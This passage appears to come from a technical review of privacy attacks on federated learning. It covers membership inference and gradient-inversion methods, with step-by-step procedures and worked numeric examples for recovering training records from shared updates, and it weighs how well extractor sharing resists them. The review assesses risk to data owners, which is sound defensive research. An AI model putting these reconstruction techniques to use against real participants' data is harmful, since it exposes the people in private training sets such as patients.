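A party that only receives the global model can use the same method. At a 0.5 percent false positive rate, it identified 27.2 percent of members on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.2 percent using the local models. With ten parties, cutting each party's data from a tenth to a hundredth of the dataset raised the proportion of members identified from 8.6 to 52.1 percent, at a 2 percent false positive rate. Increasing the number of parties to 100, each still holding a hundredth of the dataset, lowered it to 22.9 percent.

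Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *FedMIA*, use the other participants' updates to estimate what a non-member looks like. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol and receives every participant's update separately. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on the candidate record and measures the cosine similarity between that gradient and each participant's update. The similarity is high when the two point in the same direction, as they tend to when the record helped to produce the update.
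2. It fits a normal distribution to the similarities of all the participants except the target. Their data don't overlap with the target's, so most of these updates can't have used the record. The server drops any extreme value in case that participant had the record.
3. It calculates how far up this distribution the target's similarity lies. If the others average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a similarity of 0.03 is higher than about 98 percent of what a non-member would produce.

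The server then averages the results over all rounds and flags the record if the average is high enough. With ten participants and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, this caught 67.0 percent of AlexNet's training images at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Averaging the similarities of the target alone caught 54.7 percent, and thresholding the loss of a single model caught 0.18 percent. In the example with 10,000 names, an attack this strong would flag about 77 names, 67 of them members. Zhu and colleagues' attack caught only 3.0 to 4.5 percent on image generators.

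More participants made Zhu and colleagues' attack stronger, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. This is likely because the attackers had different access. Chang and colleagues' result comes from the global model, in which each added party dilutes the others' contributions. A server that sees separate updates avoids this dilution and gains another example of a non-member with each added party. Zhu and colleagues say that secure aggregation blocks their attack because it hides the individual updates.

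Uneven data also raised the success rate. The attack caught 98.4 percent of members when Zhu and colleagues gave each participant a very different mix of classes. Part of this result is trivial, because if a participant has only a few classes, a record's label already reveals a lot about whether the participant could have it. Uneven data are also the usual reason for keeping heads private, so the people most likely to consider extractor sharing often have uneven data.

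Neither attack transfers directly to extractor sharing, because the slope attack needs class scores and FedMIA needs the gradient of a classification loss. If participants share extractors repeatedly, a server could still compare each participant's extractor update with a gradient computed through a substitute head, using the other participants' updates for reference. These references would be less reliable than under full update sharing because each participant trains its extractor through a different private head. If four parties share extractors only once, a recipient testing one party's extractor could compare it with at most two other parties' extractors and its own.

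### What remains without a head or a loss

An adversary with only an extractor has three options.

An attacker who has only the feature extractor can fit a substitute head and use it in place of the private one to compute the loss and gradients on each candidate record. This could work if training pushed the features of training records deep into the region of their own class, because a head trained on other examples would then also be unusually confident about them. It would fail if most of the memorisation were in the private head.

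A substitute head would be easy to obtain for the domain-name classifiers that Drichel and colleagues studied. Each party already trains a new head on the extractors it receives, and it could train one on a single party's extractor in the same way.

The adversary can also read the hidden activations. Nasr and colleagues found that the output of the layer below AlexNet's class scores was almost as useful as the scores for identifying training records. However, their attack learned from records already known to be in the same model's training data, and a recipient may have no such records.

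The remaining option, which needs neither a head nor a label, is to compare altered copies of one input. The adversary crops, flips or recolours a picture in several ways and checks how similar the resulting feature vectors are. If training included such copies of the picture, the extractor may have learned to give them nearly the same features.

#### Encoders that never had a head

Contrastive learning trains an extractor, usually called an encoder, on unlabelled data so that two altered copies of the same picture get similar features and copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. In the federated version, participants exchange updates to the encoder, and there is no classification head.

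In *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked such an encoder as a participant in its training. Their basic attack adapts EncoderMI, an earlier attack on centrally trained contrastive encoders. The adapted attack makes several altered copies of a candidate image, computes the similarity between every pair of their feature vectors, and passes the three highest similarities to a small classifier that the attacker trained on known members and non-members. Its accuracy was 91.4 percent on CIFAR-10, 93.2 percent on CIFAR-100 and 90.5 percent on photographs of house numbers.

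They also treated the output of each encoder layer as a set of class scores. The early layers barely separated members from non-members. In the final output, the highest score averaged 68.1 percent for members and 18.1 percent for non-members, and late in training this attack did better than comparing copies. A combination of similarity, loss and highest score worked earlier in training, when the other methods were right only about 60 percent of the time.

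These accuracies are probably close to a worst case. Chen and colleagues trained the starting model for 500 rounds before the experiment to speed up overfitting, and the rise in accuracy from about 60 percent early on to more than 90 percent later shows how much the attack depends on overfitting. The test also included many members. Judging by the reported precision and recall, the attack on CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged roughly 11 percent of non-members, so in the example with 10,000 candidates, only about 8 percent of those flagged would be members.

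The result applies only partly to the extractor of an ordinary classifier. A contrastive encoder's training directly rewards similar features for altered copies of the same picture, and an attacker can closely approximate its loss because it needs no label. A classifier's training rewards the right class score, with similar features for altered copies at most a side effect. For domain names, it isn't clear what the equivalent of a cropped photograph would be.

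#### Frozen layers in someone else's model

Transfer learning comes closer to one-time extractor sharing. A developer takes a "teacher" model that someone else trained, freezes some of its early layers, replaces its head and trains the remaining layers on new data. The resulting "student" contains part of the teacher's extractor but none of its head.

*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker with white-box access to a student model could identify the teacher model's training records. The attacker trains a shadow student from scratch on data like the student's, so it contains nothing from the teacher. The attacker then runs the same images through both students and treats the difference between their hidden features as the teacher's influence. Distance thresholds are used to classify a candidate record as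 a member of the teacher's training set, the student's or neither, based on how far its features lie from these differences and from the features of data like the student's.

The teacher was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the first three of its five parts frozen, the attack's accuracy was 58.1 percent when the student learned CIFAR-100, 63.2 percent for flower species and 72.8 percent for cats and dogs. The attack's accuracy rose as more of the teacher was frozen. For cats and dogs, it was 63.7 percent with two parts frozen, 66.4 percent with three and 80.9 percent with four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 52.7 to 68.1 percent.

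The trend is plausible, and it counts against one-time sharing, which freezes the whole extractor. The exact values are less reliable. The paper gives both 72.8 and 66.4 percent for what appears to be the same experiment, cats and dogs with three parts frozen. An attack was right 73.2 percent of the time on the complete ResNet50 teacher but 80.9 percent on a student that contained four of its parts, although an attacker with less of the model should not do better. Wu and colleagues also report averages without a true positive rate at a low false positive rate, so the results don't show whether an attacker could identify any single record with confidence.

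#### Withholding the extractor instead

Sarmadi, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning through Feature Extraction*, compared shared with locally trained extractors. Two parties trained classifiers under a cryptographic protocol that hid their data from each other during training, and one of them then ran the attack by Nasr and colleagues on its finished model. The team compared three arrangements:

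- Both parties' encrypted raw data train the whole network.
- Both parties use one extractor trained on data that is open to everyone, and train only the classifier on each other's encrypted features.
- Each party trains its own extractor on its private data and keeps it. The parties join the encrypted features from both extractors and train a classifier on them.

The attack worked best in the first arrangement, less well with the shared extractor and worst with locally trained extractors, where its membership estimates stayed close to 50 percent. The ranking was the same for handwritten digits, synthetic data and card-fraud records. Locally trained extractors also gave the best classifiers overall. For the digit seven, which the attacking party had few examples of, they reached 97.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.2 percent with the shared extractor and 95.1 percent without cooperation.

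Sarmadi and colleagues' local arrangement resembles the one in the domain-name study, except that the attacker received only the classifier on top of the other party's extractor, never the extractor itself. The low leakage is a benefit of withholding the extractor, not evidence that sharing one is safe. The shared extractor in the experiment contained no private data because the parties trained it on open data. An organisation that can get an accurate enough extractor from public data can share it without exposing any of its own records.

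### Small groups are easier to attack

A one-time extractor is trained on a single party's data, so it draws on fewer people's records than an averaged model does. Jung and colleagues measured the effect of smaller groups in a related setting, where federated learning sorts participants into clusters and trains one complete model per cluster. With 200 participants and images of handwritten digits, an attack was 81 percent accurate against a minority cluster with 10 percent of the participants and 51.5 percent accurate against the majority. Accuracy was 63 percent when the minority made up 30 percent of participants, and 52 percent when the two clusters were equal in size.

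This agrees with Chang and colleagues' result that smaller local datasets leak more. It suggests that a party with few records takes a greater risk by releasing its own extractor than by contributing to an average, if the others can't isolate its updates. The four organisations in the domain-name study had large training sets, which should reduce their exposure, although these experiments can't show by how much.

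### The gap that the 2021 study named

In 2021, Drichel and colleagues could not find any membership inference attacks on partial models, but such attacks now exist. EncoderMI and the attack by Chen and colleagues need only an encoder. Wu and colleagues tested whether records were in a teacher model's training data by using layers without their original head.

These experiments only partly fill the gap, because none of them withholds the head of an ordinary classifier and compares the attack's success on the extractor with its success on full updates computed from the same records. None tests a substitute head either, although that is the most obvious attack on the domain-name extractors. Bai and colleagues list partial sharing as one of four defences against membership inference, but the layer-by-layer results suggest that leaving out only the last layer is a weak defence. An organisation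 can estimate the exposure of its own extractor by planting marked records, called canaries, in its training data and measuring how many of them an attack finds.

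## Reconstructing training examples from full updates

Unlike membership inference, gradient inversion needs no candidate record. How much it recovers depends mainly on the type of network, how many examples went into the update and how many training steps the participant took. For one common type of layer, dividing one part of the update by another gives the exact input.

### Dividing one gradient by another

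In a fully connected layer, each neuron adds up all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and then adds a constant called the bias. For neuron j, with weights w_j and bias b_j, the output is:

z_j = w_j · x + b_j

Let g_j be the output gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as z_j increases. A small increase in one weight changes z_j by that amount times the matching input, and a small increase in the bias changes z_j by exactly that amount. The two gradients are therefore:

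gradient for w_j = g_j x

gradient for b_j = g_j

Dividing the first by the second cancels g_j and leaves the input x.

Suppose a layer with two neurons receives the input (2, −1), and the output gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. The weight gradients are then (1, −0.5) and (−0.4, 0.2), and the bias gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. Dividing either neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives (2, −1), so the server can recover the input from one neuron without the label or any other layer. If the layer has no bias, the server still gets a scaled copy of the input. For an image, this is usually the same picture with the wrong contrast.

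Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that a layer's input can be recovered this way for any fully connected layer in a network, as long as at least one output gradient isn't zero. If all the earlier layers are fully connected too, the server can work back to the raw input. In many image classifiers only the head is fully connected, and its input is the feature vector, so a full update computed from one record reveals that record's feature vector. Drichel and colleagues rated model inversion a minor threat to shared extractors partly because the owner never shares this vector, but sharing the head's gradient as well removes that protection.

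#### Averages over several examples

Participants normally average gradients over a batch, which blends the inputs. Suppose one neuron receives the input (2, −1) with output gradient 0.5 and the input (0, 3) with output gradient 0.3. The average weight gradient is (0.5, 0.2) and the average bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (1.25, 0.5), which is five eighths of the first input plus three eighths of the second. If the output gradients were 0.5 and −0.3, the result would be (5, −7), which lies far outside the range of the two inputs.

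The ratio is exact again if the neuron is inactive for one of the examples. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, and its output gradient is then also zero. If the neuron is inactive for (0, 3), the averages are (0.5, −0.25) and 0.25, and their ratio is (2, −1), which is the other example.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use such neurons to unpick a whole batch:

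1. The server divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives one candidate input per neuron.
2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the network, tries every possible label, and compares the resulting bias gradients with those it received. A real example fits with its correct label, while a blend fits with none.
3. It subtracts the contribution of each confirmed example from the update.
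4. It starts again, because a neuron that was active for two examples may now have only one left.

In the example above, a server that has already recovered (2, −1) from another neuron can subtract that example's share, (0.5, −0.25) and 0.25, from the blended gradients. This leaves (0, 0.45) and 0.15, whose ratio is (0, 3).

They tested the attack using a single gradient step on randomly initialized networks with 1,000 neurons in a fully connected first layer. A server that only observed recovered 99.7 percent of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7 percent of a batch of 128 and 17.5 percent of a batch of 256. It recovered every smartphone motion-sensor record in a batch of 64 and 47.5 percent in a batch of 128. It recovered 48.4 percent of the handwritten digits in a batch of 64 and 1.7 percent in a batch of 128.

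The attack stops making progress when every remaining neuron is active for at least two unknown examples. Unusual examples are the most exposed because they activate neurons that few others do. In one batch of 256 images, the server recovered 61, starting with atypical and mostly darker pictures. This suggests that with medical or financial records, the people who differ most from the rest of the batch run the greatest risk.

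### Guessing an input until its gradient matches

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at many positions in the picture. Their gradients sum contributions from all those positions, so a single division can't isolate the input. The adversary can instead search for an input that would have produced the observed gradient.

For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by a weight of 1 and adds a bias of 0, the correct answer is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the weight is then x². If the server observes a gradient of 4, a guess of 1 gives 1, which is too small, and a guess of 3 gives 9, which is too large, so the search moves towards 2. An input of −2 also gives 4, but the gradient for the bias is x itself, and its observed value of 2 rules out −2. A real network provides thousands or millions of such equations.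 Researchers disagree about whether these equations leave only one realistic solution and whether a search can find it.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the standard version of this search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker fills an image and a label with random numbers, computes their gradient and measures its squared distance from the observed gradient. The attacker then repeatedly makes small changes to the image and label to reduce that distance. The recovered pictures were almost identical to the originals, but the networks had random weights, and the team had made the search easier by replacing the ReLU activations and removing the strides (steps by which a layer skips positions). The attack also reconstructed most of each of three sentences from a language model's gradient, starting from random words and taking about 30 steps.

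Geiping and colleagues adapted the attack to standard networks. They compared only the direction of the two gradients, using cosine similarity, because a gradient's size mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They also penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels to favour smooth, natural-looking pictures. They assumed that the attacker knew the label.

Researchers usually measure reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. At 20 dB, the typical pixel error is 10 percent of the brightness range, and at 14 dB it is 20 percent. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 19.8 dB against an untrained ResNet and 14.0 dB against a trained one, while the older distance measure and search method reached 10.3 and 6.9 dB. Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer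 network, but the results varied widely. Two pictures of fish were clearly recognisable, while the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing. They still recovered several images from the average gradient of 100.

The attacker has to reproduce the participant's computation, so it needs every layer up to the loss, including the head. It also needs the number of examples and their labels, which it can often work out beforehand from the head's gradient. If the participant took several steps, knowing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps helps the attacker reproduce those steps.

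The attack in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) uses the leak from a fully connected layer to recover the feature vectors of 32 ImageNet photographs from the gradient of VGG-16, an older image network. It then searches for pictures that produce those vectors and match the gradient. In tests with added noise at least as strong as the gradient, the quality of the reconstructions varied from picture to picture.

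### Recovery from a single step

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tested Geiping and colleagues' attack on sets of 64 images. Larger batches, larger images and deeper networks all made the reconstructions worse. A single image was harder to recover from a 50-layer ResNet than a batch of 64 images from an 18-layer one. This contradicts Geiping and colleagues' view that deep networks are as vulnerable as shallow ones.

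Trained models also leaked less than untrained ones. A trained model's gradients for different images are more alike, so a wrong guess can match almost as well as the right one. A participant's first updates to a new model are therefore the most exposed to reconstruction. In membership inference, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues' server learned more from late rounds than from early ones.

Repeated labels also made recovery harder. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, reconstruction quality fell from 22.0 dB when all the labels were different to 20.0 dB when two images shared a label, 18.4 dB when three did and 14.0 dB when all four did. A participant whose data cover only a few classes therefore gets some protection from reconstruction, although the same kind of imbalance made membership inference much easier in FedMIA.

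#### Modern networks

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* gives the strongest evidence that recovery is hard. The researchers gave a passive server favourable conditions: a single image, a single training step, known labels and targets chosen because they seemed vulnerable. They attacked five modern networks trained on ImageNet, using 224 by 224 pixel images. Only Swin-T revealed part of its image, and its reconstruction was almost pure noise when the batch contained two images. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T revealed faint traces of colour, and ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T revealed almost nothing.

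Small design choices strongly affected leakage. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, one version of ResNet-18 leaked recognisable pictures, while another with the same depth and width did not. The only difference was whether normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, came before or after each convolution. The resistant version became vulnerable when participants normalised with fixed values instead of values computed from the current batch. Batch-dependent normalisation seems to hinder reconstruction because the unknown images affect every step of the computation.

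The normalisation layers can also help the attacker. They usually keep running averages of batch statistics, which participants may share with the update. With the usual setting, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's own value. The server knows the old average, so it can compute the batch's value as ten times the new average minus nine times the old. If an average rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the batch's value was 2.0. Using these exact values gave better reconstructions than using the running averages, which earlier attacks used.

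The same study attacked three object detectors, which find and label objects in photographs. None of them leaked an image when participants trained normally, even with one image per update. One detector, YOLOv8-nano, revealed faint structure when trained with fixed normalisation, but people don't normally train it that way.

### Recovery after many local steps

Under federated averaging, an update is a sum of gradients, and the participant changes the weights after computing each one. Geiping and colleagues' method compares this sum with a gradient at the starting weights, so the match gets worse as the participant takes more steps.

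*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tested this on CIFAR-100 images with one to five passes through the local data. When the server treated the update as a single gradient, the reconstructions reached only 10.5 to 11.6 dB. When it knew the training settings and simulated the local steps, they reached 11.5 to 15.2 dB. The researchers concluded that federated averaging itself offers protection and recommended running several local steps as a defence.

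Newer attacks weaken that conclusion. In *NL-SME*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) let the search choose a point near the straight line between the starting and final models, compute the gradient of the guessed images on either side of it, and compare the average of the two gradients with the update. This avoids replaying the local steps. The participant in their main test had 50 CIFAR-100 images and trained in batches of ten.

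| Method | After 100 local steps | After 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' matching at the starting weights | 14.9 dB | 12.0 dB |
| Earlier method with one learned point on the line | 21.5 dB | 18.2 dB |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 26.1 dB | 23.9 dB |

Reconstruction quality was highest at 25 local steps and then declined. Mixing in other participants' updates did little to stop the attack. The reconstructions still reached 25.1 dB when the target's update made up 75 percent of the mixture and the average update of four others made up the rest. Xia and colleagues did not test an equal average over many participants, which would hide each participant's update much better.

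Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, used seven points along a curve between the two models. Their results were similar, at 26.5 dB after 100 steps and 23.2 dB after 250. They also examined why a single point is not enough. Even with access to every intermediate model and the private images, the best single gradient had a cosine mismatch of 0.024 with the true average direction after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250. Averaging gradients at just two points on a fitted curve cut these values to 0.008 and 0.014. All the attacks they compared performed worse when they reduced the number of classes in the participant's data from 100 to 10.

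These results show that taking many steps is not a reliable defence when a participant has few images. With 50 images and 250 steps of ten images each, every image contributes to the update 50 times. A participant in McMahan and colleagues' example takes a similar number of steps, 240, but has 600 records. In Xia and colleagues' tests, reconstruction quality fell as the local dataset grew from 10 to 200 images, although the number of steps rose as well. Their main tests used small convolutional networks with random weights and gave the attacker the labels, so they come close to a worst case for a first round.

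### Why the studies disagree

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reconstruction is practical. They surveyed federated learning studies and software to identify realistic conditions, and found that batches usually contain 16 to 64 examples and that about 70 percent of projects start from ordinary random weights. Their tests covered batches of up to 64, up to 12 local steps, early and late rounds, pretrained models, ImageNet and two sets of medical images. They report that their attack, FEDLEAK, still reconstructed data with high fidelity.

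The FEDLEAK paper argues that earlier attacks failed because the search stopped too soon, not because many different images fit the gradient equally well. On small networks, an earlier attack ended with a gradient distance of about 0.15 to 0.2. Adding visible noise to the true image moved its gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack's result was not close to a match. The paper also compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. A ResNet10 for digit images has about 4.9 million parameters, each giving one equation, while a batch of 128 images has only 100,352 unknown pixels. FEDLEAK matches only the largest entries of the gradient and looks slightly ahead before each step, which makes the search more stable.

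*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the gradients of many modern networks don't contain enough usable information about the image. The researchers tested this by starting the search from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. On Swin-T, adapted for small images, every starting point led to an accurate reconstruction. On three other networks, the result was only as good as the starting point. A lack of information would explain this, but so would a search that gets stuck near its starting point. Fan and colleagues' count of equations doesn't settle the question, because millions of equations can still be nearly redundant. The experiments show that strong attacks fail on these networks, but a better search might still succeed.

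Most of the disagreement comes from the conditions that each team tested.

| Study | Network | Weights | Examples and steps behind one update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Fully connected first layer | Random | 64 to 1,024 examples, one step | Exact recovery of most of a batch of 128 on five of eight datasets |
| Xia and colleagues | Mainly small convolutional networks | Mainly random | 10 to 200 images, 5 to 250 steps | Clear images in the main test, with 50 images |
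| Fan and colleagues | ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and a vision transformer | Random and pretrained | Batches of up to 64, up to 12 steps | High fidelity reported |
| *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* | Five modern ImageNet networks | Trained | One or two images, one step | Partial recovery from one network, with one image |

The results at the two ends of the table are compatible, since an attacker can recover a whole batch from an untrained network with a fully connected first layer but may be unable to recover even one picture from a trained modern image network. Fan and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the last row because they also include pretrained models and large images. The choice of networks and the measure of success may partly explain the difference. Fan and colleagues used image-quality scores and asked three volunteers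 whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same thing. The team behind the last row attacked a single target in each setting and relied partly on visual inspection, because the usual scores did not reliably separate good reconstructions from bad ones. In Xia and colleagues' tests, FEDLEAK reached only 14.4 dB after 100 local steps and 11.7 dB after 250, no better than Geiping and colleagues' attack. Those step counts are far above the 12 in FEDLEAK's own evaluation.

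Prior knowledge of what images look like also affects what an attack reconstructs. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* excludes attacks that get this knowledge from a pretrained network, although one of them, GradViT, has reconstructed 224-pixel pictures from the gradients of vision transformers. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tested an attack that searches through the outputs of an image generator. The attack produced plausible pictures of the right class even when the researchers replaced the real gradient with random noise. Those pictures came from the generator and the label, so a convincing reconstruction is evidence of a leak only if it resembles the private image more closely than other images of its class.

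All these findings concern a passive server. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* reports that a server that alters the model can recover much more, but that participants can detect the changes by inspecting the model.

In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Evidence that modern image networks resist reconstruction would not have answered that concern, because the pilot used tables of patient data. Models for such data often begin with a fully connected layer, which can allow exact recovery.

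For the four organisations in the domain-name study, the amount of data behind each update matters more. In the best federated variant for Endgame, each update covered a full pass through about 446,000 names. The largest batch in the experiments above had 1,024 examples, of which a passive server recovered at most 4 percent. These experiments give no direct evidence that anyone could rebuild individual names from such an update, but they can't rule it out because they didn't test recurrent networks that read short strings.

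## Reconstructing training examples when only part of the network is shared

Gradient inversion on full updates uses the gradients of all layers and usually the weights of the head. Sharing only part of a network gives the attacker less of this information. The amount of protection depends on whether participants send a finished extractor, an extractor update in every round, or updates to a few small modules added to a public model.

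### Running a finished extractor backwards

An attacker who receives a finished extractor can try model inversion, which searches for an input that produces a chosen feature vector and needs neither a label nor a head. The attacker starts from a random input, computes its features and measures their distance from the target. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how small changes to each part of the input would affect that distance, then adjust the input to reduce it.

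Suppose an extractor computes the sum and the difference of two numbers. Each pair of features matches exactly one input, so (3, 1) can only come from (2, 1). Real extractors discard some detail, so several inputs may fit the same features, and a search for the input may find one that only resembles the original.

An attacker can use the same extractor to convert both feature vectors back into inputs, but can't tell from it which one came from a private record. For this reason, Drichel and colleagues judged model inversion a minor threat in 2021. Their argument is sound when the attacker wants to rebuild a particular record, and the two obvious ways around it look weak.

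An attacker could attach a substitute head to the extractor and search for an input that scores highly for one class. The result would be typical of the class and mix patterns from many records. It could be sensitive if each class were one person's face. But the attacker would need labelled examples of a class to train the substitute head, so they would already have pictures of that person.

An attacker who knows the starting weights could instead treat the total change in the extractor as one large update and try gradient inversion. Xia and colleagues succeeded after 250 local steps, but with only 50 images and the complete model. An extractor that is shared once has usually been trained for far more steps on far more data, and the recipient never sees the head used to train it, which changed throughout training. With training sets as large as those in the domain-name study, this attack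 is unlikely to recover individual names.

### When feature vectors travel as well

The 2021 argument depends on the owner keeping the feature vectors, but some single-round knowledge-sharing methods would naturally send them. *Parametric Feature Transfer* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative, FedPFT, in which all participants use the same public extractor. Each participant fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the feature vectors of each class and sends only the mixture's parameters. The server draws artificial feature vectors from these mixtures and trains a head on them.

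The team attacked the real feature vectors to show why participants shouldn't send them. The private data were the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and the attacker had the dataset's 50,000 training images, which come from the same source. The attacker ran its own images through the extractor and trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the resulting vectors back into pictures. It then used the model on the vectors it had received. The attacker needed to run the extractor but not to read its weights.

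The team removed the 1,000 test images that most resembled a training image, because the generator had memorised near-duplicates. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for the other 9,000.

| Source of the picture | Average over all images | Best 1%, chosen by the attacker | Best 1%, chosen by comparison with the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features, ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Real features, masked autoencoder | 15.6 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
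| Features drawn from FedPFT's mixtures, ResNet-50 | 12.7 | – | 14.7 |
| Most similar training image | – | – | 14.7 |

The attacker chose its best reconstructions without seeing the originals. It generated ten pictures from each feature vector and kept the cases where the ten were most alike, since similarity suggests that the vector determines the picture.

The evidence is clearer for the masked autoencoder than for ResNet-50. With the masked autoencoder, the pictures the attacker chose had a typical pixel error of 13 percent of the brightness range. The most similar training images had an error of 18 percent, even though the researchers used the originals to select them. With ResNet-50, the attacker's choices only matched that baseline on PSNR and did worse on structural similarity (0.358 against 0.500), a measure closer to human perception. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden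 parts of pictures, so its features probably keep more visual detail.

Pictures rebuilt from the mixtures were about as close to the originals as the most similar training images were. In this test, knowing roughly where a class's feature vectors lie was not enough to rebuild the individual images. Someone who has only the extractor knows even less, which supports the 2021 argument. But the extractors were public models, so the results don't show whether an extractor's weights contain traces of private data.

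The results also help explain why Holmes and colleagues' reconstructions of domain names were poor. Their feature vectors held only 45 numbers, whereas a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 learned features for a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 numbers.

A party can also release feature vectors unintentionally. If it shares its extractor and later sends updates to a head on top of it, the head's gradient can reveal the feature vectors, as it does in full updates. This risk arises in FedConcat, where participants train a joint head on their combined extractors.

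### The exact leak doesn't depend on the head

In repeated extractor sharing, a private head doesn't stop the exact leak from a fully connected layer in the extractor. The head affects only each neuron's output gradient, which cancels when the server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient.

For example, suppose a neuron receives the input (2, −1) and one participant's head produces an output gradient of 0.5. The weight gradients are then (1, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. If a different head produced an output gradient of −3, the weight gradients would be (−6, 3) and the bias gradient −3. In both cases, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input (2, −1).

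A private head would therefore not protect a network for tabular data that begins with a fully connected layer. But in the many image classifiers whose only fully connected layer is the head, keeping the head private removes the exact leak.

A private head also helps when an update covers several records. The batch attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs the head both to check each candidate and to subtract a confirmed example from the update. A server without the head could still look for repeated ratios, because two neurons active for only the same example give identical ratios, while ratios that blend several examples rarely match. This would probably identify the most unusual records in a batch, but the server couldn't subtract them to uncover the rest.

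Text models can also leak information through their input layer, which is usually a table with one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Only the rows for tokens in the batch have a non-zero gradient, so the update reveals which tokens the participant used. Keeping the head private doesn't prevent this, because the table is part of the extractor. Participants can avoid the leak by freezing the table. The leak matters less for a classifier that reads domain names character by character, because its table has only a few dozen rows and almost any large batch uses them all.

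### Why gradient matching needs the head

For convolutional layers, the attacker has to use gradient matching, which needs the head to compute the gradient for each guess.

Suppose an extractor multiplies its input x by a weight of 1 and adds a bias of 0, and a private head multiplies the result by v. The target output is 0 and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the extractor's weight is then v²x², and the gradient for its bias is v²x. If x is 2 and v is 1, the server receives 4 and 2.

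If the server knew v, the value 4 would limit x to 2 or −2. Without v, 4 also fits x = 1 with v = 2, x = 4 with v = 0.5, and infinitely many other pairs. The server can still find x without knowing v by dividing 4 by the bias gradient, 2. In a convolutional layer, however, this division gives only a weighted average of many patches of the picture, so the ambiguity about the head remains.

In the small digit classifier described earlier, the private head adds 1,290 unknowns to the 784 pixels of a single image. The attacker can search for the head and the image together, or fit a substitute head on its own labelled data. It needs to do neither if the server supplied the initial head and the participant took only one training step.

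An unknown head may give less protection when there are only two classes, as in the domain-name classifiers. Their head is a single weight vector, so the gradient it passes back to the extractor is always that vector multiplied by a number that depends on the record. The attacker would need to estimate only the vector's direction, and might approximate it by training a substitute head on its own domain names.

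### Recovering data from some of the layers

Several teams have tested what an attacker can recover when the gradients of some layers are missing. Their attackers still knew all of the model's weights, including the head's. These experiments therefore show the effect of withholding the head's gradient, but not of keeping its weights secret.

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, ran three optimisation attacks, including the one by Geiping and colleagues, on three small image classifiers. None of the attacks recovered anything meaningful from the gradient of a single layer, so the team gave them the gradients of two neighbouring layers at a time. They repeated each attack from random starting points and counted how often the result passed a threshold for similarity to the original.

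In the smallest network, LeNet, leakage fell steadily from the first pair of layers to the last. In the two deeper networks, it was highest in the middle layers. The last pair leaked least in all three networks, so the layers a participant would withhold were the least useful for reconstructing images. Mixing the target's gradient with gradients from ten times as much other data made reconstruction very difficult.

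An attack on text gave a very different result. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) attacked BERT, a language model with 12 transformer layers, while it was being trained to classify sentences. A transformer layer updates the numbers for each token by combining them with those of other tokens, in a step called attention. They adapted LAMP, an earlier attack that matches gradients and uses a language model to order the recovered words, so that it could match any chosen part of the gradient.

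They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order. A score of 100 means the two texts are identical. The table gives the scores for a dataset of short English sentences.

| Gradient available to the attacker | Share of parameters | One sentence | Two sentences | Four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
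| Whole model | 100% | 80.0 | 58.9 | 43.8 |
| All transformer layers | 77.69% | 80.4 | 66.3 | 46.5 |
| First transformer layer only | 6.47% | 58.7 | 48.6 | 38.9 |
| One attention matrix in the first layer | 0.54% | 65.0 | 40.7 | 35.9 |

The second row leaves out the token table and the layers above the transformer, including the head. This did not reduce the score, so withholding the head's gradient gave no protection against an attacker who knew its weights.

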